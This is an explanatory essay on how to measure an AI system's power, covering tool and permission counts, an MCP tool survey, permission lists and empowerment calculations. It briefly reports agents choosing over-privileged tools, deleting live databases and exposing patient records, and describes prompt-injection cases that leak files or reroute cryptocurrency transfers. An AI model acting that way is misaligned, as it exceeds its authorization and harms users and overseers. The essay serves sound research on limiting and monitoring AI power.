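# Measuring an AI system's power by its actions, reachable states and resources

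## What it means to measure an AI system's power

An AI system's power is its ability to achieve a wide range of goals, whether or not it uses that ability. This definition comes from the dispositional view of power in philosophy. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) presents a mathematical theory of AI behaviour based on it. In the paper's examples, money gives a person power because it helps with many aims, and someone in restraints has little power because most aims have become harder. Both examples hold whatever the person wants. The definition is appealing for AI largely because it may be possible to estimate how much a future system could do, even though nobody can be sure what goals it will pursue.

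Researchers want to quantify power for several reasons. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives two. First, an AI system might amass power, and recognising this requires some way to measure it. Second, people might lose control through many small transfers of power to AI systems, each unremarkable by itself, so someone has to track how much power people still hold.

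The first worry already arises in practice at AI companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers are delegating AI research to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision. Agents led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Governments have difficulty telling how far this process has gone, because each company discloses such figures voluntarily and uses its own metrics. The figures show why outsiders are asking for something they can count, but the share of work that agents lead is not yet a measure of power, because it doesn't show what the agents could do with their position.

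Evidence on the second worry is thinner. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) is the first systematic large-scale study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants. It found assistants writing complete scripts for value-laden personal decisions, and users appeared to follow these scripts word for word. The potential for disempowerment also became more common over time in user feedback data, for uncertain reasons. The study covers individuals in particular situations because that is feasible to study, and does not address whether society as a whole is losing control.

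A numerical measure of power would also help with more routine decisions, such as which system to trust with a job. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, argue that anyone delegating decisions to an AI should weigh its accuracy, its values and its "reach", meaning the acts it has available. Reach can count for or against delegation, because an agent with more options faces different problems from the ones its principal would have faced, such as high-stakes automated negotiations. If those problems are better, a somewhat misaligned agent with wide reach can be a better choice than a perfectly aligned agent with little. But even an agent whose choices the principal trusts may be a poor choice if the problems are worse.

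Finally, designers may want to measure an AI system's power in order to limit it. Under the principle of least privilege, long established in computer security, a program gets only the permissions its task requires. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same for AI systems. A designer can apply the principle to a single permission without measuring power, but capping a component's total power requires measurement, because the designer has to know when one set of permissions gives more power than another.

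### Power, capability, authority and agency

People often use "power" loosely for three other things. One is *capability*, or skill at particular tasks. A model that writes excellent code for breaking into networks keeps that skill on a computer with no network connection, but it has almost no power to break into anything from there. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use the word "efficacy" for an agent's causal impact, which depends on how much control the agent has within its environment and how consequential that environment is. They grade it from 0 to 5. An agent that can only observe gets 0 in every environment. A tightly constrained agent acting directly on the physical world gets 3, and so does an agent with intermediate control that can act only through human intermediaries. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that the grades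 are rough heuristics, but unlike a skills test, they reflect how the same model can have very different efficacy depending on the tools and setting its developer gives it.

Regulation has begun to reflect this. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies must consider a model's capabilities, its propensities (such as a tendency to make things up) and its affordances, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. Affordances are the resources and opportunities a model has for affecting the world, such as access to tools.

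*Authority* is permission to act. Suppose a company gives an AI system its banking credentials and an instruction never to pay more than $500 without approval. The credentials are what Stix and colleagues call an affordance, and the instruction limits the system's permissions. If no technical control enforces the limit, the system has the power to move any sum the credentials give access to, even though it only has authority to pay up to $500 without approval. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that technical access can exceed authorization, and that a system may influence a person who holds decision rights it lacks. A review of a system's permissions can therefore understate its power. A system can also have authority without power, for example if it has permission to sign contracts but no means of signing them.

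*Agency* is the coherent pursuit of goals. The nearest thing to an experimental measure here comes from Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, who tested how far language models use the skills they have. Their score is 0 when a model does no better than random choice and 1 when it does as well as its own skills allow:

(actual performance − random performance) ÷ (best performance its skills allow − random performance)

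In one task a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of each block's height. Most models estimated heights reasonably well when that was the whole task, but much worse when it was one step in building something, often because they took too few measurements. The models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The experiment still shows that a model can have a skill and fail to apply it in a larger task, and that experimenters can measure the difference.

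A system can have a lot of agency and little power, or the reverse. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, pursued victory very consistently but could do nothing outside the game. A search engine gives its users access to an enormous range of information but pursues no goals of its own. Power as defined here does not depend on use, so low agency does not reduce a system's power, though it may reduce the danger.

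### Four proposed measures

Gooen's *Formalizing Agents, Power, and Authority* lists four simple measures of power in a table. The page is part of an online framework on delegation risk, the harm that may follow from handing tasks to AI systems. The table gives a method for each measure, and a higher value on any of them counts as more power.

| Measure | What the assessor does |
|---|---|
| Action-space size | Lists the actions available to the system |
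| Resource access | Audits the resources it controls |
| Influence reach | Maps whom and what it can affect |
| Reachable states | Simulates or proves which states of the world it can reach |

Gooen's framework is exploratory writing with illustrative formulas and numbers, and nobody has tested it at scale on AI systems. According to *About This Site*, Ozzie Gooen was the main author and wrote it over a few days with substantial help from Claude, Anthropic's language model. Domain experts have not extensively reviewed most of its roughly 100,000 words. *Worked Examples*, a companion page, gives AlphaGo 0.75 out of 1 for agency and 3 out of 100 for power, while GPT-4 gets 0.35 and 35. These scores are Gooen's estimates, so they illustrate the distinction between agency and power but are not evidence for it.

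The proposal also has an internal gap, because Gooen defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, but none of the four measures refers to goals. Gooen gives no argument on the page that counting actions or auditing resources tracks this ability. It seems plausible that they often do, since a system with more tools can usually do more, other things being equal. Problems arise when other things are not equal, or when two of the measures give conflicting results. The wording can also mislead, because Gooen later uses "capability" to mean power multiplied by agency, whereas here it always means skill at tasks.

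The table is still useful because it lists the measures people tend to use when comparing systems. Gooen also proposes using such scores to set a "power budget", under which no component of a larger system gets more power than it needs.

### A small vocabulary

Much of the formal work on power describes the world as a Markov decision process, or MDP. A simple example is a robot vacuum cleaner in a flat whose only rooms are a hall and a kitchen. A *state* is a complete description of the modelled world at one moment. This model includes only the robot's location, so it has two states. An *action* is something the robot can do in a state, in this case stay or move. The model also includes the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. If the door sticks one time in ten, moving succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was.

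A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state, such as "in the hall, move; in the kitchen, stay". A *reward function* represents a goal by assigning a number to each state. If the kitchen needs cleaning, the kitchen might get 1 and the hall 0. Swapping the numbers gives the same robot in the same flat a different goal.

The *discount rate*, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. At 0.5, a reward one step away counts for half and a reward two steps away for a quarter. If the door never stuck, a robot that starts in the hall and follows the policy above would collect 0 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, which adds up to 1. With the sticking door, the expected total falls to about 0.95. No other policy does better for this goal, so this total is what Turner and colleagues call the optimal value of starting in the hall.

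A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states. "Hall, kitchen, hall" and "hall, hall, hall" end in the same place, but only the second satisfies the goal of never entering the kitchen. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a goal like this to show why a list of final states can leave out something a person cares about.

An MDP without its reward function describes everything the robot can do, but not what would be worth doing. Much of the dispute is over whether this description is enough to measure power.

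### Two systems with three moves each

Two invented systems make the dispute concrete. Each makes exactly three moves, every move works with certainty, and either system may repeat a move.

The display system has 12 buttons. Each button puts a different message on a screen, replacing whatever was there. The screen starts blank, and the system's state is the message now showing.

The office system has 3 tools. One pays a fixed sum, one hires a person and one signs a standard contract. Later actions never cancel earlier ones. The system's state is the number of payments, hires and contracts it has made so far, each starting at zero.

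The display system has 12 actions and the other system has 3. If more actions mean more power, the display system is much more powerful, but the number of actions may not be a good measure of power.

Most people would probably choose the office system, and they might do so for either of two reasons. The first is that its actions combine, whereas the display's third message erases the first two, and this affects the range of outcomes each system can produce. The second is that hiring someone matters more than changing a sign, which is a judgement about the importance of the outcomes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include importance in their grades, but the definition of power as a range of outcomes does not. The setting could also change the answer. If the screen hangs in a control room where staff act on whatever it shows, the display system has effects well beyond the screen, even though it has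 the same buttons as before.

### Three camps

Some would start by listing what an AI system has access to. Stix and colleagues advise deployers to ask whether the task needs each affordance, and then to consider every action that affordance could enable. They focus on these external factors because the role of capabilities and propensities in a loss of control is still poorly understood. Three of the measures in Gooen's table (actions, resources and influence) are inventories in this sense. Inventories are practical because an organisation can list credentials and tools today without a model of the world. But a payment tool and a button each take up one line in such a list, and there is no obvious way to weigh one entry against another.

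Another approach is to count the states a system can reach. This accounts for how actions combine and overwrite each other's effects, but it requires a model of what each action does. A related measure is *empowerment*, introduced by Klyubin and colleagues in 2005, which measures in bits how much information an agent's actions can carry into later states. The two measures can diverge when several agents share a world. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes an assistant that reduces a bystander's influence while every state stays accessible through the actions of others. A measure of accessibility alone does not detect this loss of influence.

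The remaining approach measures attainable goals. Turner and colleagues average the best achievable reward over many reward functions, a measure they call POWER. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) instead estimate the effective number of goals a person can attain, given a model of how that person behaves. They object that empowerment lacks a clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals. According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, empowerment concerns how much influence someone could exercise, while attainment concerns how achievable a set of candidate goals is.

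That last approach is closest to the definition of power, but somebody has to supply the goals, and the result depends on which ones they choose. The display system can attain all 12 goals, and the office system none, if every goal is a message for the screen, but the display system can attain none if the goals are hiring targets and contracts to sign.

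## Counting tools and permissions

An assessor can count an AI system's actions without choosing goals for it. Developers usually list the system's tools and permissions in configuration files before it runs, so the assessor can count them without a model of the world or a forecast of the system's behaviour.

### The case for counting

Tools are a sensible place to start because a language model by itself only produces text. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a *harness* is software that translates the model's outputs into actions and feeds the results back, while a *scaffold* is software that gives the model access to particular tools and services. In cybersecurity, according to *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), what an agent can do often depends less on the model than on what its tools allow it to inspect,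 run, query and check.

According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025), reading an agent's code costs less than observing the agent at work and avoids any harm the agent might do during a test. It can also reveal a problem early in development, and it could work for very large numbers of agents.

Perhaps the best argument for counting permissions is that it fits the rule of least privilege. Administrators who follow that rule already remove permissions, and each removal lowers the count. Many permissions could be removed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and another analysis that found excess privileges in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, the code-hosting site. A count includes unused permissions, as it should if power does not depend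 on use. An activity log would miss most of this excess because it records only the permissions that accounts use.

Agents also use excess permissions when they have them. The same paper cites a test with 544 scenarios, in which 6 of 11 language-model agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time when one with fewer permissions would have been enough.

A thorough count has to cover more than a list of tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege at five levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step requires the chosen tool, what arguments the agent may pass to it, how much data the tool returns, and how much authority a sub-agent receives. A tool that can pay one supplier up to $50 and a tool that can pay anyone any amount look the same in a list of tools, because they differ only in the arguments they accept.

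### From fixed calls to computer use

The simplest action for a language-model agent is a typed tool call, which names an operation and supplies its arguments, such as a payee and an amount. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that the service receiving the call can check who is calling, reject badly formed arguments and record the request. An agent with a code tool can write and run a script. An agent with computer use looks at screenshots and controls a mouse and keyboard, so one action may be a single click.

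Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, compare these interfaces with two others.

| Interface | What the agent issues | Main advantage | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tool calls | Predefined, structured requests | Restricted scope makes them safer | They keep no state between calls, and each tool needs its own format |
| Code | Scripts, often in Python | Scripts can use loops, conditions and stored results | Scripts can fail, and containing them is risky |
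| Curated interface | Commands in a simplified shell or code editor | It uses little of the model's context | Someone has to design and maintain it |
| Computer use | Clicks and keystrokes, guided by screenshots | It works with almost any program on a screen | It is slow, brittle and exposed to malicious instructions |
| Robotics | Continuous motor commands | It acts on the physical world | Responses lag, and skills learned in simulation transfer imperfectly |

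Action spaces have widened from fixed calls towards code and general control of a computer. As they widen, a list of tools becomes shorter and less informative. A list of fixed calls shows what an agent can do, whereas a code tool is a single entry that covers almost anything a program on that machine could do. Motor commands vary continuously, so there is no natural way to count them. Zhu and Cai describe the choice between typed calls and graphical control as a trade-off between explicit meaning and coverage. A click can reach nearly any visible control, but its effect depends on the window layout, the timing and what is on the screen.

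Sometimes users have no permission list to consult. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. One of them, ChatGPT's agent mode, gives the model a remote browser, and they found no way to set any permission policy for it.

Zhu and Cai also separate *action coverage*, the range of tools, applications and devices an agent can use, from the agent's competence and from assurance that it works as intended. The size of an action space measures only coverage, so it can increase when a developer connects a model to a tool that the model uses badly.

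### The study of 177,000 tools

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) reports the first systematic measurement of agents' action spaces. It covers tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Developers publish small programs called MCP servers, each of which provides one or more tools to any agent that connects to it.

Stein searched GitHub for repositories that mentioned MCP servers and had at least one star, a user's mark of interest, then added entries from Smithery, a registry of such servers, for a total of 73,338 candidates. Stein used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, to help filter out documentation and unrelated code. After removing duplicates and servers without clearly described tools, Stein had 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

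To estimate use, Stein matched 3,854 of the servers to monthly downloads from two software registries, covering November 2024 to February 2026. These figures measure installations, not how often agents called a tool. Stein counted each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it, which gives extra weight to servers that bundle many tools.

Sonnet 4.5 then classified each tool's *direct impact* as perception if the tool reads data, reasoning if it analyses data or concepts, and action if it changes something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. It classified *generality* by separating narrow tools, which work in a constrained setting such as one company's service, from general ones such as web browsers. Stein graded *stakes* by matching tools to occupations and using a US government survey that asks workers how their decisions affect other people and their employer's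 reputation or finances. Occupations that score above 75 out of 100 are high-stakes, and those from 50 to 75 are medium-stakes.

People with graduate degrees in machine learning labelled samples without seeing the model's answers. Their labels matched the model's 81% of the time on direct impact and 72% on generality. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.7 for direct impact but only 0.3 for generality, so the findings about general tools are less reliable.

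| Class | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| Narrow | 85.7% | 54.6% |
| General | 14.3% | 45.4% |

Half of the published tools only read data (perception tools), but the share of downloads that went to tools that change things (action tools) rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. Among tools from registered companies, it rose from 21% to 71%. The share that went to general-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50%. The two trends are connected, since 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers were of servers that could act, and 95% of downloaded perception tools were narrow.

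Software work accounted for 67% of published tools and 90% of server downloads. Most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration, but finance had unusually many action tools for high-stakes work. The number of servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

The total number of public tools grew about 36-fold over the same period, from roughly 4,888 to 177,000. Stein concludes that the action space of AI agents is increasing rapidly. Developers certainly have more tools to choose from, but no agent has all 177,000, and an agent with the same ten tools as a year ago has not gained any new actions. On the other hand, the total leaves out private tools. Public tools can also give early warning of features in AI products. For example, an unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub in December 2024,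 months before Anthropic and OpenAI added calendar tools to their own products.

Stein grades the action space as well as counting it because tools differ so much in what they make possible. Tools for irreversible actions have allowed agents to delete live databases and expose patient records. An agent with only reasoning tools could have misled its user but could not have deleted anything itself. Stein argues that five changes expand the action space and amplify risk: from perception to action, from constrained to unconstrained settings, from low to high stakes, from small-scale to widespread use, and from human to AI authorship of the tools. Widespread use and AI authorship affect society's total exposure but do not make any single agent more powerful. Direct impact, generality and stakes are therefore the useful grades for comparing two agents.

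On those grades, the display system's 12 buttons and the office system's 3 tools are all narrow action tools, and only the stakes grade could distinguish them. Stakes is the roughest of the grades because it is scored by occupation rather than by tool. A tool that processes medical images can get the high stakes score of a medical occupation even though it cannot authorise a prescription.

The method can also track how many developers install a browser tool, but not what agents do with the browser. Stein expects the method to stop being useful if agents start building their own tools as they need them. The share of new servers with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

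### Scoring an agent from its code

Stein's study describes a whole market, whereas Cihon and colleagues score individual applications on autonomy, meaning an AI system's ability to carry out decisions without human oversight. Their pilot covered ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for AI agents. Three researchers graded each as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. Two of these, the actions available to the application and the environment it operates in, determine its impact. The other three concern oversight: how freely agents interact with each other, how often they consult a person, and how easily someone can see what they are doing.

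The grades depend on particular settings in the code. For actions, an application that can only hold a conversation gets the lowest grade, one with preconfigured tools gets the middle grade, and one that can run arbitrary code gets the highest. The researchers looked for a line that turns code execution off and took its absence as a sign of the highest grade. For environment, the highest grade goes to applications that run directly on the host computer rather than inside a container, a sealed-off area that limits what software can change.

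Eight of the ten applications got the highest grade for actions, and the other two got the middle one. Seven got the highest grade for environment. The researchers agreed substantially overall (kappa 0.64), but their kappa for actions was only 0.30, the lowest of the five properties graded. Developers can add custom tools or a second framework, so the relevant code may be far from the setting the researchers checked.

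The low kappa is a problem for the case for counting, because listing actions was supposed to be the easy part. It may be partly a statistical artefact, since kappa can be low even when raters seldom disagree if nearly everything gets the same grade. But a scale that gives eight of ten applications the top grade also does little to tell them apart. The scale would not separate the two invented systems either. Both have preconfigured tools, so both would get the middle grade for actions, even though one has 12 buttons and the other has 3 tools.

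The overall autonomy profile does not measure power either. Logs and dashboards, for example, help people notice an agent's actions without changing which actions it can take. Stein's later study treats autonomy as depending on how a developer configures an agent, and the action space as depending on the agent's tools.

### A permission list for agents

On Android, an app has to request access to the camera or the user's location. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) adapted this permission system for MCP servers in *AgentBound*. They matched 16 uses of AI agents from the research literature to the Android permissions each would require. They then dropped permissions that only make sense on a phone, merged overlapping ones and added some for desktop computers. The resulting list has 18 permissions, such as reading files, running system commands and recording audio.

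Language models read the code of 296 popular MCP servers and wrote a permission list for each. Outgoing network access appeared on 83.1% of the lists, reading environment variables on 79.6%, and reading files on 74.1%. Environment variables are stored settings that often contain access keys. Just under half of the lists included writing files.

Bühler and colleagues checked these lists in two ways. They sent 96 of them to the servers' developers, about three-quarters of whom never replied. The reported accuracy of 80.9% works out to 17 acceptances and 4 rejections. Two of the researchers also wrote lists by hand for 48 servers, and 96.5% of the individual entries matched. But a typical server needs only three or four permissions, so an empty list would already match roughly 80% of entries. The exact match between 28 of the 48 lists and the handwritten ones is stronger evidence.

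The list is useful for security when software enforces it. In tests, such software stopped a mapping server that secretly redirected its requests to an unknown address. It could not stop an attack in which an agent received instructions to reroute cryptocurrency transfers, because the transfers went through a permitted channel.

The list is a very coarse measure of power. Outgoing network access counts as one permission whether a server checks the weather or moves money. If the display and office systems both worked through online services, each would need only that permission, and both would score 1. Users can limit a permission to a particular folder or web address when a server runs, which helps to show where an agent can act, but not how much it can do there.

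### Number of actions times average impact

An obvious remedy is to weight each action by severity. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) counts the medium- and high-risk tools that an agent can see at each step. This count treats transferring funds and updating an event as equally severe, so the paper adds a weighted score. It also checks whether agents can still see the tools their tasks require, because hiding every tool would also produce a low score.

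*Formalizing Agents, Power, and Authority*, the page that lists the four simple measures, has a formula for the part of a system's power that comes from its actions:

power from actions = number of actions × average impact

The formula appears to combine two facts about a system, but the number of actions cancels out. Suppose a system has *n* actions with impacts I₁, I₂, …, Iₙ. The average impact is their sum divided by *n*, and multiplying by *n* gives back the sum:

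*n* × (I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ) ÷ *n* = I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ

On the same page, Gooen already measures the scope of an agent's authority this way, by adding up the impacts of all the actions the agent has permission to take.

A plain count is the special case in which every action has an impact of 1. Otherwise, the ranking can depend on how impact is estimated. Suppose each of the display system's 12 buttons has an impact of 1, for a total of 12. If the office system's payment tool has an impact of 2, its contract tool 3 and its hiring tool 5, its total is 10 and the display system ranks higher. Raising the estimate for the hiring tool from 5 to 8 brings the office system's total to 13 and reverses the ranking, although neither system has gained or lost an action. Gooen gives no unit for impact and no procedure for estimating it, so an assessor could defend either ranking.

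Estimating impact also requires work that counting was meant to avoid. To judge the impact of a payment, an assessor needs some model of the world to work out what the money could bring about. If impact includes how much the results matter, the assessor also needs a view about which results are important.

Adding up the impacts of single actions, even if each estimate is perfect, does not capture what the actions can do in combination. Bühler and colleagues describe an agent with one tool that reads files and another that fetches web pages. An attacker could use a hidden instruction to get the agent to read a private file and send the attacker its contents in a web request. Neither tool could leak the file alone. The sum also fails to show that the office system's actions accumulate and the display's do not.

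## Counting reachable states

An assessor can look at where whole sequences of actions lead instead of adding up the impacts of separate actions. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) argued for this approach in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, while looking for a general motive that could guide animals and robots. In their examples, an agent that has a hundred actions but always perceives the same result has no control over the world, whereas an agent that can reliably bring about either of two states it can tell apart has two futures to choose from.

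In a companion paper, *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv considered counting actions and gave two reasons against it. Different actions can have the same result, and one action can have different results on different occasions. Counting distinct results solves the first problem, but accounting for chance requires information theory.

### The reachable set

The *n-step reachable set* contains every state that a system could be in after *n* actions from its current state. When chance plays no part, an assessor can find this set by listing the states that one action can lead to, then listing the states that one more action can lead to from any of those, dropping duplicates, and repeating until the system has taken *n* actions. The score is the number of states on the last list.

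Klyubin and colleagues counted the reachable states for an agent on an infinite grid that can step in four directions or stay put. After *n* steps it can be in any of 2*n*² + 2*n* + 1 cells, which is 5 cells after one step, 13 after two and 61 after five. Five steps allow 3,125 different action sequences, an average of about 51 per reachable cell. Many of these sequences end in the same cell because they differ only in the order of their steps or contain steps that undo each other.

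The count also depends on the objects the agent can use. When the researchers put a fixed box on the grid, it blocked some paths, so an agent close to it could reach as few as 58 cells in five steps. When the agent could push the box, it could reach about 221 combinations of its own position and the box's from the best starting positions. But if the agent could not sense the pushable box, the count went back to 61, because the original measure includes only differences the agent can sense.

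Requiring a system to sense the effects of its actions is awkward when measuring an AI system's power, though it makes sense for an organism that has to choose its next move. If an AI system sent thousands of emails and never saw the replies, the measure would leave out what people did after reading them. An assessor can avoid this by counting states of the world instead of the system's sensor readings.

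### Allowing for chance

Suppose a machine has a single button, which displays one of 12 messages at random. The machine can reach 12 states, but the person pressing the button cannot control which message appears. *Empowerment* accounts for this lack of control by measuring how much the choice of actions determines the result.

The calculation starts with *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If a state *s* has probability p(*s*), the entropy H(S) is the sum of −p(*s*) log₂ p(*s*) over all the possible states. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and 12 equally likely messages have an entropy of 3.58 bits. *Mutual information* is the uncertainty about the final state minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows which actions the agent took:

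I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

For the random machine, both terms are 3.58 bits, so the mutual information is zero. Knowing that someone pressed the button does not help predict the message.

Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action. If the display system from the running example always showed the same message, it would score zero, even though its 11 other buttons worked perfectly well. To measure what an agent could do, Klyubin and colleagues take the highest mutual information that any way of choosing between action sequences can produce:

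empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S) over all probability distributions on action sequences

Information theorists call this maximum channel capacity, and they developed it to find the highest rate at which a noisy line can carry messages. Here the actions are the messages sent, and the later state is what arrives. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) compare the calculation to removing whatever controls the agent and studying the "empty shell" that remains. This fits the idea that an agent has power whether or not it uses it.

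Without chance, empowerment is simply the logarithm of the number of reachable states. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a review of the field, prove this in a few lines:

1. Each action sequence leads to exactly one state, so H(S | A) = 0 and the mutual information equals H(S).
2. If there are *N* reachable states, H(S) is at most log₂ *N*, which it reaches when all *N* states are equally likely.
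3. The agent can make them equally likely by picking one action sequence for each state and choosing among those *N* sequences with equal probability.
4. Empowerment is therefore log₂ *N*.

The logarithm changes the scale but not the ranking, and each extra bit means twice as many reachable states. When chance is involved, raising 2 to the power of the empowerment gives what Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, call the effective number of successor states. They calculated it for a simulated taxi with six actions, whose moves went in a random direction 20% of the time. Three actions in a row allow 216 sequences, but in the cases they plotted the effective number ranged only from about 5 to 16. It was higher near a waiting passenger, because picking someone up gave the taxi another way to change the world.

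### A robot and a sticking door

When the robot vacuum cleaner is in the hall of the two-room flat, it can always stay there, and an attempt to move to the kitchen succeeds with probability 0.9. The robot can reach two states, so a plain count gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

Suppose the robot chooses each action half the time. It ends up in the kitchen with probability 0.45 and in the hall with probability 0.55, which is 0.993 bits of uncertainty. Knowing that it stayed removes all the uncertainty, while knowing that it tried to move leaves 0.469 bits. The average is 0.234 bits, so the mutual information is 0.993 − 0.234, or about 0.758 bits.

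The mutual information reaches its maximum of 0.763 bits when the robot tries to move 45.6% of the time, slightly less than an even split. This maximum is the robot's one-step empowerment, and it corresponds to 1.70 effective states instead of 2.

The 1972 Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds this best mix for any number of actions. It starts by giving every action sequence the same probability, then calculates how much each sequence's results differ from the average results under the current mix. It raises the probability of sequences that differ more, lowers the probability of the others, and repeats these steps until the answer barely changes. For the robot, the difference is initially 0.86 bits for staying and 0.65 bits for moving, because moving sometimes leaves the robot in the hall too. The first round cuts the probability of moving from 50% to 46.4%. Further rounds bring it to 45.6%, where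 the difference is 0.763 bits for both actions.

The method quickly becomes computationally demanding because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the number of moves. With 12 available actions, three moves give 1,728 sequences and ten moves give about 62 billion. Salge and colleagues describe a shortcut that keeps only the few sequences that contribute most to empowerment, extends those by several more moves, and repeats the selection. In continuous worlds, every action ends in a slightly different place, so without noise every agent would get the maximum score. Jung and colleagues add a little random noise to represent limited precision.

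### Scoring the display and office systems

The display system and the office system involve no chance, so scoring them only requires counting. After three moves, the display can show any of 12 messages, and there are 10 ways for the office system's tallies of payments, hires and contracts to add up to 3. The display system therefore scores slightly higher, at 3.58 bits against 3.32.

Most people would probably not expect this result, and it depends on the office keeping only tallies. If the office also keeps a dated ledger, hiring someone and then paying them leads to a different state than paying first and hiring later. There are then 27 end states, and the office system scores higher.

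| What the assessor counts | Display system | Office system |
|---|---|---|
| End states after one move | 12 (3.58 bits) | 3 (1.58 bits) |
| End states after three moves, with tallies only | 12 (3.58 bits) | 10 (3.32 bits) |
| End states after three moves, with the order of office actions | 12 (3.58 bits) | 27 (4.75 bits) |
| Trajectories over three moves | 1,728 (10.75 bits) | 27 (4.75 bits) |

The ranking also depends on the number of moves. The display system can never have more than 12 end states, while the office system's number keeps growing with each move. With a fourth move, the office system would have 15 possible tallies, so it would lead even without the ledger. Its eventual lead under either description supports the intuition that actions that build on each other give more power than actions that erase each other.

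Even the rule that both systems must use all three moves affects which system ranks higher. If they could stop early, the display would have 13 end states, including the blank screen, and the office system would have 20 tallies. The office system would then rank higher after only three moves.

Counting trajectories again favours the display system, by 1,728 to 27. Every action sequence in these two systems produces its own trajectory, so counting trajectories is the same as counting action sequences. The same happens when a state includes a full history. The office system's 27 end states with a ledger are its 3 × 3 × 3 possible action sequences, and a display with a log of past messages would have 1,728 end states. Salge and colleagues warn that when an agent can sense every action it has ever taken, its empowerment is the logarithm of the number of action sequences wherever it is. A very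 detailed description of the state therefore turns the measure back into the count of actions it was meant to improve on. How finely to divide states is a problem for every measure of this kind.

An assessor who ignores trajectories can also miss effects of the system's actions. If the display shows an evacuation order and then the weather, its end state is a weather report, but the building may be empty. The assessor can fix this case by including people's locations in the state. More generally, Klyubin and colleagues allow the result to be the whole sequence of sensor readings instead of the last one.

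*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) proposes that agents try to keep as many future paths open as possible. At each step, the agent's reward is the entropy of its choice of action plus, with a separate weight, the entropy of the state that follows. Later steps count for less. This may work well as a theory of exploration, but it would be a poor measure of power. An agent gets credit for having many actions even if they all do the same thing, and it can also get credit for randomness it does not control. In one simulation, giving more weight to the entropy of states made an agent more attracted to a room where it moved at random whatever it did.

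### How far ahead to look

The measure can detect only what the system could reach within the *horizon*, the number of moves the assessor considers. Klyubin and colleagues point out that an object the agent could use has no effect on the agent's empowerment until it comes within the horizon, when empowerment jumps. For example, if a system needs two moves to obtain an administrator's password, it looks harmless to an assessor who considers only one move.

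A longer horizon can make the count less useful. Klyubin and colleagues measured an agent's empowerment from each cell of a 10-by-10 maze. With one step, the agent could reach between 2 and 5 cells, depending only on the walls next to it. With ten steps, it could reach between about 23 and 85, and cells with a shorter average distance to the rest of the maze tended to score higher. But with enough steps, an agent can reach all 100 cells from anywhere, so every position gets the same score. Two systems that can both eventually reach every state would also get the same score, even if one needed an hour and the other a year.

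No horizon is obviously correct for an AI system. One defensible choice is the number of actions it can take before a person would check its work, because it can act without interruption until then.

Discounting replaces the sharp cut-off with a gradual one. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) ends each run at a random time and treats the state at that moment as the result. Runs last one step on average at a discount rate of 0.5, and 19 steps at 0.95. The rate affects which positions look powerful. In a grid of two rooms joined by a narrow door, the doorway and the middle of each room scored high at the lower rate. At the higher rate, the scores peaked around the door, because an agent there can quickly get deep into either room.

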